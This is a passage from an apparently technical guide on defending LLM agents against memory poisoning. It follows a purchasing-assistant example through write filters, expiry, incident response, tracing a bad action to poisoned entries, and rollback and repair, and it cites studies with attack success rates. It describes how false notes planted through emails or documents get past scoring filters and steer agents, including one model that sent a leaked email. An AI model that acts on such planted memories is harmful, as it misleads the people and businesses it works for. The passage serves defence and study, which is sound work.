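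An investigator could therefore start with the log of approvals instead of the whole memory. However, the proof assumes that the approvals were right. Each approval is for an exact value and a named tool, but isn't limited to a particular task, date or amount, so a buyer who approves a supplier's account number for a £50 payment has approved it for every later payment with the same tool.

### Letting a model decide what to save

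If people are too slow, the owner can have a language model judge each entry. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents such a defence, AM-Sentry, and an attack to test it on, GhostWriter. GhostWriter sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false but politely worded claim, for example that a colleague has a new address. Without a defence, five memory systems running on four models stored the claim about 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases.

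AM-Sentry has three write policies. The loosest asks only whether a note will be useful. The middle one has a model score the note from 0 to 1 on how identifiable its origin is (*o*), how reliable it is (*r*), how useful it is (*u*), and how close its type comes to an instruction (*t*). Two formulas combine the scores:

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

risk = *t*(1 − *o*)

AM-Sentry saves the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The scoring guide gives an untrusted email 0.2 for origin and a workflow 0.7 for type. If the purchasing assistant's false note received those scores, its risk would be 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56, just under the limit. Plain facts score 0 for type, so their risk is zero whoever sent them. Contact details score 0.1, so a false address like the one in the example has a risk of at most 0.1.

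AM-Sentry's strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any note that the model flags as potentially harmful. A second model then checks for signs that the note manipulated the first. AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval, dropping any that are irrelevant to the current request, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make outside claims that nobody can verify, or contradict trusted information.

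The middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned notes with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% across those two models and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. When Torres and colleagues added the retrieval screen to the strictest policy, the whole attack succeeded in under 12% of cases on the first three models and 20% on Llama.

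That is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that any given entry is clean. At a 15% admission rate, if the outcomes are independent, ten differently worded attempts have an 80% chance of getting at least one note into memory. Torres and colleagues also tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, and chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

Answer quality appears to suffer little in ordinary use. In the tests with A-MEM, most models' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale under the stricter settings. However, such scores can hide missing memories. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four other defences on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, with at most 4.5% more tokens. But the defence that filtered memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and an audit found good grounds for only 2 of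 50 sampled removals.

### Taking away recall

*Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences on nine open models in May. One of them, Memory Sandbox, is based on the idea that a model can't act on poison in memory it can't read. In the first of the test's four sessions, the agent found a fake compliance memo and saved its rule that an outside auditor must receive a copy of every email. In the last session, the user asked for a project status email.

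| Where the defence acts | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 88.6% |
| The user's messages | Relevance filter; injection filter | 88.9% each |
| Retrieved documents | Injection filter; small model as judge | 88.9% each |
| System prompt | Four security rules | 77.8% |
| Memory tools | Memory Sandbox | 11.1% |

The memo arrived as a document, so the filters on the user's messages never checked it. The two document filters checked it every time and let it through. Both were weak, one trained on 60 texts and the other a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so stronger filters of the same kinds might catch more.

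In the last session, Memory Sandbox removes the tool that reads stored values, though the agent can still list their names. It stopped every attack on eight models and none on the ninth, QwQ-32B, so the 11.1% comes entirely from one model. Without a defence, QwQ-32B had drafted the email but declined to send it. With Memory Sandbox, it could no longer recall the rule, took the instruction from the original memo instead, and sent the email in all 40 runs. Leong had also selected the nine models because they were vulnerable in an earlier screening, and left out two Claude models that resisted the attack.

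Leong reports that Memory Sandbox did not reduce the agents' utility, since they completed every harmless task. But each of these tasks was the same status email, which the agents could evidently write without reading any stored values. The purchasing assistant could hardly choose a supplier without reading them. The poison also stayed in memory in every run, so an owner who turned recall back on would still have to find it. Memory Sandbox suits sessions that have powerful tools but need little memory, such as paying invoices that a person has already approved.

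### Expiry and separate stores

Much of what the purchasing assistant saves is soon out of date. Suppose 32 of its 40 daily entries are quotes, stock levels and order statuses that the system deletes after 14 days, and the other 8 are meant to last. On day 75, the memory contains 32 × 14 = 448 short-lived entries and 8 × 47 = 376 lasting ones from the suspect window, for a total of 824 entries to read instead of 1,880.

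Expiry works only if a summary expires as soon as any of its sources does, and if using an entry doesn't renew it. Otherwise the false note, which the assistant consults for almost every order, would never expire. The owner could also keep outside content long-term only if someone has approved it. The note would then have been deleted on day 45 unless a buyer had approved it. An investigator could still find the deleted text in the write log.

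Hiding old entries from the model is a weaker measure than deleting them. The framework in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) prunes stale memories before they reach the model's context. If the pruned memories stay in the store, a change in the search settings could bring them back.

Keeping separate stores for separate users and tasks limits how far poison can spread. If supplier notes make up a quarter of the 824 entries and have their own store, the investigator can start with those 206. The other stores are clear only if no session wrote to them after reading the supplier notes, since that session could have copied the poison into them. Copying a private entry into a shared store can also spread poison, so it should need approval like any other sensitive write.

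### What has to stay writable

Chen and Di Pietro argue that an agent must keep rewriting its own files to remember context, learn and adapt. The last row of their results supports this, because the only lock that blocked every attack also blocked every normal change. The problem is worse for the purchasing assistant than that row suggests, because its most useful notes, such as which suppliers deliver late or quote too high, come from dealing with outsiders, and an attacker wants to influence those same notes. The false note would still be among the 206 entries.

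Some memory will always need checking, but the objection doesn't show that the amount has to be large. With expiry in place, the assistant adds 56 lasting entries a week, which a reviewer can read in about half an hour. The owner can then schedule a human review every week instead of every 28 days.

| Measure | Entries that no longer need review | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only instructions and settings | Everything in the locked files, if the hashes match the verified state | The ability to adjust its own rules and settings, which an operations agent needs constantly |
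| Source labels that limit authority | Outside entries and their descendants, but only for the actions the check covers | The ability to act at once on outside information, such as a supplier's new bank details |
| Approval | Outside entries that nobody approved, if the system keeps them from the model | Speed, and some of a buyer's attention |
| Expiry | Deleted entries, if no summary outlives its sources | Older history, such as past prices |
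| Separate stores | Stores that no session wrote to after reading the poisoned one | Lessons from one user or task that would help with another |
| AM-Sentry | None | Some legitimate notes |
| Memory Sandbox | None | All stored values in the sessions where it applies |

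## How to trace a bad action back to the memory that caused it

When accounts raises its question on day 75, the investigator knows for certain only that the purchasing assistant has been sending orders to a single supplier without asking anyone else for a quote. One of the assistant's 3,000 saved entries may be the reason, or the cause may lie outside its memory. A hasty clean-up would destroy the evidence needed to find out.

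### The first hours

1. Suspend the agent's access to payments, email and other tools that affect the outside world.
2. Stop every write to the memory, including background jobs that merge notes and schedules that delete old snapshots or log records.
3. Save the text of any open session, then copy the memory, instruction files, settings, search index and logs to storage the agent can't reach. Hash these copies and work only on duplicates.
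4. List what the agent did during the suspect window, starting with actions that someone can still reverse.
5. List every other agent that shares its memory or reads what it writes.

The list of actions also helps show when the memory was poisoned. If the company's order records show that the assistant first skipped the three quotes on day 33, something was probably wrong by then. The list of other agents matters because those agents can pass the poison back. A budgeting agent that reads the assistant's supplier summaries may have saved the false preference in its own memory, and the assistant could pick it up again after a clean-up.

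The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a playbook for memory injection. Software monitors new entries for shifts in meaning, duplicates and suspicious reasoning. If it flags an entry, the responder blocks access to that part of the memory, isolates the session, and sends analysts a memory snapshot, the logs and the suspected queries. The analysts compare the entry with earlier, harmless reasoning. They then delete or relabel the bad records, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning.

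This order protects the evidence because the analysts get the snapshot before anyone deletes anything. The framework's general advice on containment is riskier. It puts forensic copies before containment, but it also lists "Reset memory" as a containment measure for models with memory. A responder who resets the memory before making the copies will erase what the investigator needs.

The playbook starts from a flagged entry and ends if the software finds nothing suspicious. The false note might well have raised no flag on day 31, in which case nobody following the playbook would have opened an incident. The playbook also has no step for listing what the agent did or which other agents were reached, although the framework's general triage covers affected users and data.

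The bigger problem is that the playbook calls for a comparison with prior benign chains but doesn't explain how anyone would know they were benign. If the analysts use the assistant's reasoning from last month, the false note will match it. Elsewhere the framework recommends switching to "safe snapshots" and rebuilding from "trusted baselines", which also requires a verified state from before the incident.

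For forensics, the framework recommends keeping the model's raw outputs, because the same input may not produce the same output again. It also warns that attackers can target AI tools used for the analysis. Asking a language model to read the memory exposes that model to the poisoned content too, so it should have no tools and no memory of its own.

### Why the model gets the blame

When a poisoned memory makes an agent break a rule, people can easily blame the model by mistake. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this misdiagnosis the Misattribution Gap. In their hypothetical example, a company's agents start putting customer IDs into board reports, against company policy. They do this because someone has planted a document that looks like official policy in their shared memory, a problem called Semantic Norm Drift. The company retrains the model and the violation stops, but it returns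 in the next reporting cycle.

They tested 70 such documents on a group of three agents, adding each one to a memory that held 90 genuine documents. Of the 70, 65 made the agents include forbidden identifiers and got past two safety classifiers, one of them trained specifically on memory poisoning, at every checkpoint.

They also offer a theorem that any sequence of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from an agent with a clean memory and a misaligned model (one with the bad tendency in the model itself). An audit of the model alone therefore can't tell the two apart. To prove this, they replace the poisoned document with harmless text that the memory search ranks equally and train the model to break the rule as often as before, so the violations look the same in both systems.

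The theorem's scope is limited because its proof treats the poisoned document and its harmless replacement as indistinguishable when no classifier flagged either one. The logs in the proof include the retrieved text, so a person who read both documents could tell them apart. An investigator can also give the same model the same task with an empty memory. A misaligned model will probably still break the rule, while a sound one probably won't.

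To test whether existing tools make this mistake, Ahad and colleagues took 64 failures that they knew came from poisoned memory and ran three methods from Who&When, a project on finding which agent in a group caused a failure. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, the result reported in the paper's abstract. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. These results show that the methods are unreliable on memory attacks, but not that they always attribute failures to the model. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company with an ambiguous answer would retrain the model anyway, which is plausible, but they didn't study what companies do.

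The agents' reasoning was often better evidence of the cause. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. The classifiers missed this because they checked only the finished report. Investigators should therefore save the reasoning wherever the provider makes it available. It will not always reveal the source, since in the other six cases the model complied without mentioning the document.

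### Three routes back

| Route | What the investigator needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the write log | A log of writes and retrievals | Where an entry came from, and when |
| Remove entries and replay the action | The memory as it was before the action, and the same model | Which entries change the action |
| Search the snapshots by halving | Regular snapshots, including an older one without the poison | When the behaviour began |

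The write log is the fastest route if it is detailed enough. Suppose the assistant placed a bad order on day 74. Three look-ups can trace the order to its source. The first shows that the assistant had retrieved five memories before ordering, including a day-60 summary of supplier preferences. The second shows the older entries from which that summary was derived, including record 1,215, the false note. The third shows that the note came from the supplier's document, in a session on day 31.

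The log shows what the assistant read before it placed the order, but not which of the five memories caused the order. The lists of older entries may also be incomplete, especially if a language model filled them in. To be safe, the investigator could treat everything a session retrieved as a possible source of everything it wrote afterwards. But the assistant consults the false note for almost every order, so this would make most of what it has saved since day 31 suspect, though replays can narrow this down.

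### Removing entries and replaying the action

The investigator loads the snapshot from the night before the bad order and repeats the request with one memory removed. The tools should return their recorded responses so that the test doesn't place real orders. The memory store as of day 75 is a poor substitute for the snapshot because the assistant may retrieve different entries from it.

Ahad and colleagues use this approach in a method called Counterfactual Composition Testing. It first repeats the task to confirm the violation, then removes memory entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often. The first removal that stops the violation identifies the cause. DriftGuard's offline tests work similarly, but rewrite a memory instead of removing it.

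The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 scenarios, or 87.5%. In a 25th, the violation did not recur, so there was nothing to trace. The method flagged no entries in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. These figures come from the sixth run of the experiment, after changes to the number of repeats and to one of the test documents. In the five earlier runs, the method found the document in 76% to 84% of all 25 scenarios, compared with 84% in the sixth, and two of those earlier runs produced a false alarm.

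In the three failures, gpt-oss-20b kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary accumulated from earlier sessions. So an entry may have caused a behaviour even if the behaviour continues after the entry is removed.

Copies of the poison create a similar problem, because removing the false note changes nothing while the day 60 summary repeats it. To get around this, an investigator can also remove all five memories, check that the assistant compares quotes again, and then put each memory back without the others. The note and the summary will each bring the bad behaviour back. With five memories, the full test takes 12 replays: one with all of them, one with none, five with a single memory removed and five with a single memory present. Running each replay three times makes 36.

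Even this can miss some combinations, such as three fragments of which any two are enough to cause harm. But five memories have only 32 combinations, so the investigator can test them all. If the assistant still skips the quotes when none of the five is present, the investigator should check the instruction files, the settings and the model.

### MemAudit's two scores

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replays with a search for entries that don't fit the rest of the memory. The first score measures how much an entry *m* contributed to a harmful action:

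influence(*m*) = harm with the full memory − harm without *m*

In the tests, harm is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The system adds up each memory entry's influence across all the harmful actions under investigation, and deletes nothing until it has examined every action.

The second score compares *m* with its neighbours, the entries closest to it in meaning:

anomaly(*m*) = Σ contradiction(*m*, *n*) × similarity(*m*, *n*), summed over the neighbours *n*

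A small language model judges how far two entries contradict each other. The system then scales both scores and combines them:

suspicion(*m*) = 0.6 × influence(*m*) + 0.4 × anomaly(*m*)

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. If removing the false note stops the bad orders, its influence might be 1 and its anomaly 0.5, for a total of 0.8. A genuine but outdated delivery note that contradicts newer entries might score 0 for influence and 1 for anomaly, for a total of 0.4, so the false note ranks first. But if the day 60 summary repeats the false note, the note's influence drops to 0 and its total to 0.2, and the outdated note ranks above it.

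Tan and colleagues tested the system on MINJA attacks. In one task, poisoned memories made the agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the other, they led shoppers who wanted a toothbrush to the attacker's product. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the system removed the highest-ranked entries.

| Task and model | Before | After, influence only | After, anomaly only | After, both scores |
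|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Removing the same number of entries at random had almost no effect, so the ranking matters. But the results depend heavily on the weights. For GPT-4o on the question task, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time with a weight of 0.4 on influence and 29% with 0.8. The reported weight of 0.6 was the best of the four compared on these same tasks, and an investigator with a different agent would have to guess which weight to use.

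The system also fails abruptly when there is too much poison. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory in the question task and 15% in the shopping task. At 25%, attacks on the question task still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up. At 24%, those on the shopping task succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned entries begin to support one another, so removing one has little effect and none of them looks out of place. (For DeepSeek on the question task at 20%, the paper reports a 10% success rate in one table and 0% in another.)

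One false note among 3,000 entries is far below that threshold. Slow poisoning could reach it sooner than the share of false notes in the whole memory suggests, because both scores depend on related entries. If most notes about one supplier are false, they may make one another harder to detect, even if they are a tiny share of all entries.

### Searching the snapshots by halving

Without the retrieval log, the investigator may not know which entries to remove, but can still find out when the behaviour began. If the owner has kept every nightly snapshot since day 28, the investigator can test one by loading it in an isolated environment, giving the assistant an ordinary order, and checking whether it asks for three quotes.

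The day 28 snapshot is clean and the day 75 snapshot is poisoned, so the poison arrived between days 29 and 75. Testing the snapshot in the middle shows which half of that period to search next.

| Snapshot tested | Correct result | Poison arrived on | If the test misses the poison, the search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 52 | Poisoned | Days 29–52 | Day 53 or later |
| Day 40 | Poisoned | Days 29–40 | Day 41 or later |
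| Day 34 | Poisoned | Days 29–34 | Day 35 or later |
| Day 31 | Poisoned | Days 29–31 | Day 32 or later |
| Day 30 | Clean | Day 31 | – |

Five tests reduce 1,880 suspect entries to the 40 from day 31, which a person can read in 20 minutes.

But the assistant won't misbehave in every run. Suppose each test misses the poison 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Four of the five snapshots are poisoned, so the search finds the right day only if all four of those tests succeed:

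0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

With three independent runs per snapshot, counting it as poisoned if any run shows the behaviour, the chance of missing the poison falls to 0.2³ = 0.008. The search then succeeds with probability

0.992⁴ ≈ 0.97

A miss always leads the investigator to date the poison too late. A miss in the first test does the most damage, because the investigator would conclude that the memory was clean until day 52 and look for the cause among the wrong entries. After finishing the search, the investigator can guard against this with little extra work by running several more tests on the last snapshot that seemed clean, with different orders so that the runs don't all fail for the same reason.

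A clean assistant may also skip a quote occasionally. If it does so in 5% of runs, three runs give a 14% chance of wrongly calling the day 30 snapshot poisoned. This error is less serious because the investigator finds nothing wrong in the entries from day 30 and goes on to read those from day 31. Counting a snapshot as poisoned only if at least two of the three runs show the behaviour would nearly eliminate these errors, but would reduce the chance of getting all four poisoned snapshots right to 64%.

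The order records can shorten the search. If the first order without three quotes was on day 33 and the poison caused it, the investigator needs to test only the snapshots from days 31 and 30. Only one of them is poisoned, so even running each snapshot once gives the right answer 80% of the time.

The search finds when the bad behaviour began, which may be later than when the poison arrived. On day 31, the memory may still contain the rule about comparing three quotes, and the assistant may follow that rule until a summary weakens it. Once the investigator has found the false note in one snapshot, they can search the text of older snapshots to see whether it was there earlier. The search for the behaviour is also reliable only if the poison, once present, stays in every later snapshot.

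An investigator who trusts the day 56 check would test only later snapshots: days 66, 61, 59, 58 and 57. All of them are poisoned, which suggests that the poison arrived on day 57. But when a search ends on the earliest day it could have chosen, the poison may be older and the day 56 check may be wrong, so the investigator should test the day 56 snapshot in the same way. It's better still to test the verified states before starting the search, since each state takes only a few runs to test.

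### How far back a trace can go

An investigator who compares snapshots can trace poison only as far back as the last verified state. Suppose the false note had arrived on day 20 and the day 28 check had missed it. Comparing the memory from day 28 with that from day 75 would show 1,880 new entries, but not the note, because both copies contain it.

Testing older snapshots doesn't really remove this limit. If the day 15 snapshot passes the replay test, the investigator can start the search from it. But the investigator is then relying on the replay test to check that snapshot, and the test covers only whether the assistant compares quotes.

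With a complete and untampered write log, the investigator can trace further back. The log links the day 60 summary to the note, and the note to the supplier's document from day 20, even if nobody checked the memory in between. The hash in the signed day 28 record still shows whether anyone has changed the earlier log since that day, but not whether someone had already changed it by then.

Such a trace explains one bad action but doesn't show that the rest of the memory is clean. The investigator can't trace another false note that hasn't yet affected an order, and the log doesn't show which entries are true. If the log shows that poison was already present on day 28, that day's check missed it. The investigator then has to suspect everything written since an earlier verified state, perhaps the setup from before the first session.

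The last verified state limits how much of the memory an investigator can call clean, but it doesn't limit how far back they can trace the cause of a particular action.

### When the log is partial or lost

A gap in the log can break the trace. In the purchasing example, the investigator needs three records: the retrieval before the order, the writing of the summary, and the writing of the note. If each record has an independent 90% chance of surviving, the chance that all three survive is 73%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. But losses are seldom random. Automatic expiry removes the oldest records first, and an attacker with access to the log would remove the most revealing ones.

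Nightly snapshots can fill some gaps in the log. If the note is in the day 31 snapshot but not the day 30 one, it was added on day 31, even if the log no longer shows which session wrote it. The investigator can then look for the supplier's document among that day's emails and downloads.

*MemMark* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) addresses the harder case in which only the final snapshot is left and someone may have edited its source labels. It hides a watermark in the choices a memory system makes when it writes. The system often has several acceptable options when it decides which older note to update, which one to link to, or whether to write "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk". MemMark gets several candidates from the model, each with a weight, and uses a secret key to choose among them in proportion to those weights. Each choice looks ordinary, but together they encode a 40-bit identifier.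 Someone with the key can later recompute the choices and check whether they match.

The system also stores a hash for each choice and a signed summary of each session. It keeps the verification data alongside the memory entries, so a backup that saves only the text would probably lose this evidence.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the identifier they could recover.

| Evidence left | Identifier recovered |
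|---|---|
| 10% of the log | 8% |
| 50% of the log | 51% |
| 90% of the log | 90% |
| Unaltered snapshot with its checking data, no log | 100% |
| The same snapshot, checked with the wrong key | 15% |

Another test involved tampering with a snapshot from A-MEM. When an attack changed the content of entries, average recovery fell from about 90% at the mildest setting to 47% at the strongest. When it deleted entries, the check still recovered the whole identifier and detected that records were missing. An investigator could therefore learn that someone had altered or removed entries, even without the original log.

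The watermark shows which system wrote the memory, not whether the contents are true. The purchasing assistant wrote the false note in the normal way, so the note would carry a valid watermark. MemMark would be more useful if someone had edited the database directly, or if a supplier of memory software disputed whose system had produced certain entries.

Watermarking may also make the memory slightly worse. Average scores on a question-answering benchmark hardly changed, but with A-MEM and the model Qwen3.6-flash, the share of relevant evidence that the memory search found fell from 59.7% to 53.3%. The owner has to accept that drawback before any incident, because MemMark can't add a watermark to choices the memory system has already made. Without the watermark, an investigator who has lost the log must rely on snapshots and replays, and can't look further back than the oldest snapshot that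 shows no sign of the poison.

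## How far to roll back, and what can be saved

The investigator has traced the purchasing assistant's bad orders to the false note from day 31, and the owner wants the assistant back in use. The simplest course is to restore the verified state from day 28, which discards all 1,880 entries from the 47 days since. Chen and Di Pietro write that a recent snapshot may already contain the poison, while an older one may be clean but too out of date to work from. An owner who instead removes only the poisoned entries has to decide which later changes to undo based on what those changes mean, because dates and file sizes don't show that.

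### What frequent backups can and can't save

In the first version of their study, Chen and Di Pietro measured how much legitimate work is lost when a backup is restored. They ran 720 scenarios, combining nine attacks, four workloads, five task orders and four backup intervals. They backed up the agent's files after every 5, 15, 30 or 60 changes. Restoring a backup undid the attack in every scenario except the 80 in which the attack had also deleted the backups.

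Only the operations agent made enough changes to compare all four intervals. On average, it lost 4 legitimate changes with a backup every 5 changes, and 35 with a backup every 60. The type of attack did not affect the loss.

These figures assume somebody has already detected the attack, so they mainly show the effect of the spacing between backups. The purchasing assistant's nightly snapshots are 40 entries apart, which limits the loss to one day's notes at most if the owner finds a false note before the next snapshot. In this case the false note went unnoticed for 44 days, and every snapshot from those days contains it. More frequent backups reduce the loss only when the owner finds the poison quickly. For slow poisoning, the age of the last clean state matters far more than the spacing between backups.

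### Full rollback

A full rollback replaces everything that shapes the agent's behaviour with an earlier version.

1. Test the day 28 state again, now that the investigator knows what to look for.
2. Block the supplier's document, so that the assistant can't save the same note again.
3. Restore the memory, instruction files and settings together in an isolated environment, and rebuild the search index.
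4. Add what has happened since, such as payments, cancelled permissions and deletion requests, from records outside the memory.
5. Run the acceptance tests described below before reconnecting any tools.

The owner needs a clean state to roll back to, but doesn't need to know which later entries are poisoned, because rolling back also removes poison that nobody has found.

The investigator's trace dates only this one note, and something else may have arrived on day 29 or 30. Reading the 80 entries added on those days takes 40 minutes, so it makes more sense to restore the day 28 snapshot and check them than to restore the day 30 snapshot and keep them unchecked.

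The loss is also smaller than 1,880 entries suggests. As in the earlier expiry example, suppose 32 of the 40 daily entries go out of date after 14 days.

| Entries discarded by the rollback | Number | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, already out of date | 1,056 | Nothing, they have no further use |
| Short-lived, still current | 448 | Get the information again |
| Lasting | 376 | Read them and readmit the good ones |

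Reading 376 entries takes about three hours. For an agent like this one, a full rollback followed by a review of the lasting entries is probably better than trying to remove only the poisoned entries.

Of the 1,120 entries in the restored state, 896 are short-lived ones that are at least 47 days old. The owner should delete these before the assistant restarts, because otherwise the assistant may order at prices that no longer apply.

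Many owners will have to build this procedure themselves. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Removal by source

If the memory system records where each entry came from, the owner can keep the current store and remove everything from untrusted sources. The recovery tool in Munirathinam's software deletes entries from sources the owner has marked as untrusted, sets aside entries from trusted sources that read like instructions, and can also remove entries with low confidence scores. A dry run lists every change before the tool makes it.

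The method needs correct labels, including the ones summaries inherit. Otherwise the tool would delete the false note but leave the day 60 summary. The method also removes a lot of good information, such as every price a supplier has quoted. The owner could limit the removal to the one supplier's documents, but would then miss any poison from other suppliers.

The scores given earlier for Munirathinam's cleaning methods come from PurgeBench, a benchmark he published separately in 2026. Its recovery score combines three measures, each from 0 to 1: the share of poison removed (*E*), the share of useful memory kept (*U*), and resistance to the poison's return (*R*).

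recovery = 2*EU*/(*E* + *U*) × *R*

The first part is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is low whenever either is low. If a repair removes 90% of the poison, keeps 60% of the useful memory and scores 0.8 for resistance, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6/1.5 = 0.72, and the recovery score is 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. Doing nothing removes no poison and wiping the store keeps no useful memory, so both score zero. With an ordinary average, each could have scored 0.5.

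Removing entries by source scored 0.64, compared with 0.036 for content scanning. It eliminated four of the benchmark's five kinds of poison, including dormant entries and poisoned procedures, but not mixed entries, which combine a harmful instruction with a legitimate fact.

But very different results can produce the same score. If the five kinds were equally common, *E* would be 0.8. A score of 0.64 could then mean that the method kept 53% of the useful memory and no poison returned, or that it kept all the useful memory but resistance was 0.72. An owner needs all three numbers to judge a repair.

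The purchasing assistant's rollback shows how much the follow-up work matters. On day 75, about 1,048 entries are still useful: 600 lasting ones and 448 current short-lived ones. The day 28 state contains only 224 of these, or 21%, so the rollback scores 0.35 even if it removes all the poison and none returns. Readmitting the lasting entries raises the score to about 0.73, and renewing the quotes and other current information brings it close to 1. If the assistant then reads the supplier's document again and saves the same note, both resistance and the score fall to zero.

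### Selective repair with replay

Deleting the day 60 summary would also lose the true supplier preferences in it. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a way to keep them.

1. Someone identifies the suspicious sources, such as the supplier's document.
2. The system follows its provenance records to every entry derived from them and withdraws those entries.
3. It repeats the writes that produced the withdrawn entries, leaving out the suspicious material.
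4. If it can't repeat a write safely, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after it.

For the purchasing assistant, the system would withdraw the false note and the summary, then write the summary again from the remaining notes.

Uyar proves that the repaired memory no longer depends on the suspicious sources if four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through recorded entries, the provenance must be complete, the list of suspicious sources must include every compromised one, and repeating a write with the same inputs must give the same result. After slow poisoning, listing every compromised source is the hardest condition to meet, and the method leaves in place everything derived from any source the list misses. Listing too many sources is safer but requires repeating more work.

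The main experiment used 32 poisoned histories, with a deterministic program in place of a language model. The table shows the results for the half that involved explicit attacks. The last two columns give the number of model calls after detection, first for a memory of separate entries and then for a running summary.

| Method | Attack still works | Useful facts kept | Calls, separate entries | Calls, running summary |
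|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deletion, full reset, or withdrawal without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and replay of everything after it | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Runs without recovery used eight calls, so the repair itself seems to have added one call with selective replay and nine with rollback. With a running summary, selective replay always fell back to rollback and saved nothing. This is a serious limitation for agents that condense their memory often, because one summary can mix material from many sessions.

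Uyar also tried selective replay with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two tasks, three times each. In one task, a poisoned note sent the agent to a restricted file whenever someone asked about reimbursements. The system withdrew four entries and repeated two writes. The agent then went back to the public travel policy and still remembered that contractors could claim $45 a day for meals. All six repaired runs succeeded and all six unrepaired ones failed, but the two tasks were among the most favourable settings for the method.

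### Repairing the actions as well as the memory

A poisoned entry can also affect an unfinished task, through a plan or a tool result that the agent is still using. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) presents a five-stage method for repairing both the memory and the task.

1. Build a graph connecting memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers.
2. Follow it from the faulty memories to everything that may depend on them.
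3. Keep whatever has independent support from a source outside the affected part of the graph.
4. Delete the faulty memories and decide which derived entries to quarantine.
5. Repeat the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The method requires a list of the faulty memories, and the agent's software must have recorded the connections while the agent was working. Missing connections leave poisoned memories in place, and false ones cause needless deletions.

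Wang and colleagues tested it on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. It produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of them, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept every harmless memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

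The recurrence rates appear to count only cases that each method had repaired, since they match 34 of 128 and 14 of 116 exactly. If so, the new method achieved 94 lasting repairs and the alternative 102. An owner who cares more about the next order than the last one should prefer the alternative, even though it repaired fewer cases initially. On a second set of 50 harder cases, the new method recovered 68%, against 54% for the next best, and only 5.9% recurred.

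Two of the method's rules would cause trouble for the purchasing assistant. Under the first, a plan counts as independently supported if it cites even one unaffected source, whether or not that source supports the whole plan. A genuine delivery record could therefore protect a plan to order without comparing quotes. Under the second, a derived memory is quarantined only if it contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier, that no clean memory contains. The statement that a supplier's quotes need no comparison has no such detail, so the day 60 summary would probably stay active.

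Wang and colleagues name MemoRepair as the closest existing method for repairing memory. It withdraws the entries derived from a faulty one and rebuilds them from the remaining evidence. It then restores the rebuilt entries along with the entries they depend on, taking into account the resources this takes. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, MemoRepair doesn't decide which plans and tool calls to repeat, so it would suit an owner whose agent has no task in progress.

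### Asking the agent to clean its own memory

An owner without any of these tools may ask the agent to fix its memory. *MemSecBench* tests this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The poison entered memory in 84.2% of the runs. The researchers then gave each poisoned agent the same neutral request, without telling it which memories to remove or keep.

The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of these cases, kept all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about a third of the cases where the agent removed the poison, it also lost at least one required harmless memory. With the same agent software and model, replacing the agent's built-in memory with another system changed the success rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

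These results may be too optimistic for an agent that has been poisoned for weeks. Each repair began right after the poison was stored, before the agent had used it in later work or derived new entries from it. The model that judged the results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the three models tested. It agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records, so the percentages may contain some error.

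It is still reasonable to have a model without tools suggest which entries to remove from a copy of the memory, as long as a person makes the decisions.

### What a rollback can break

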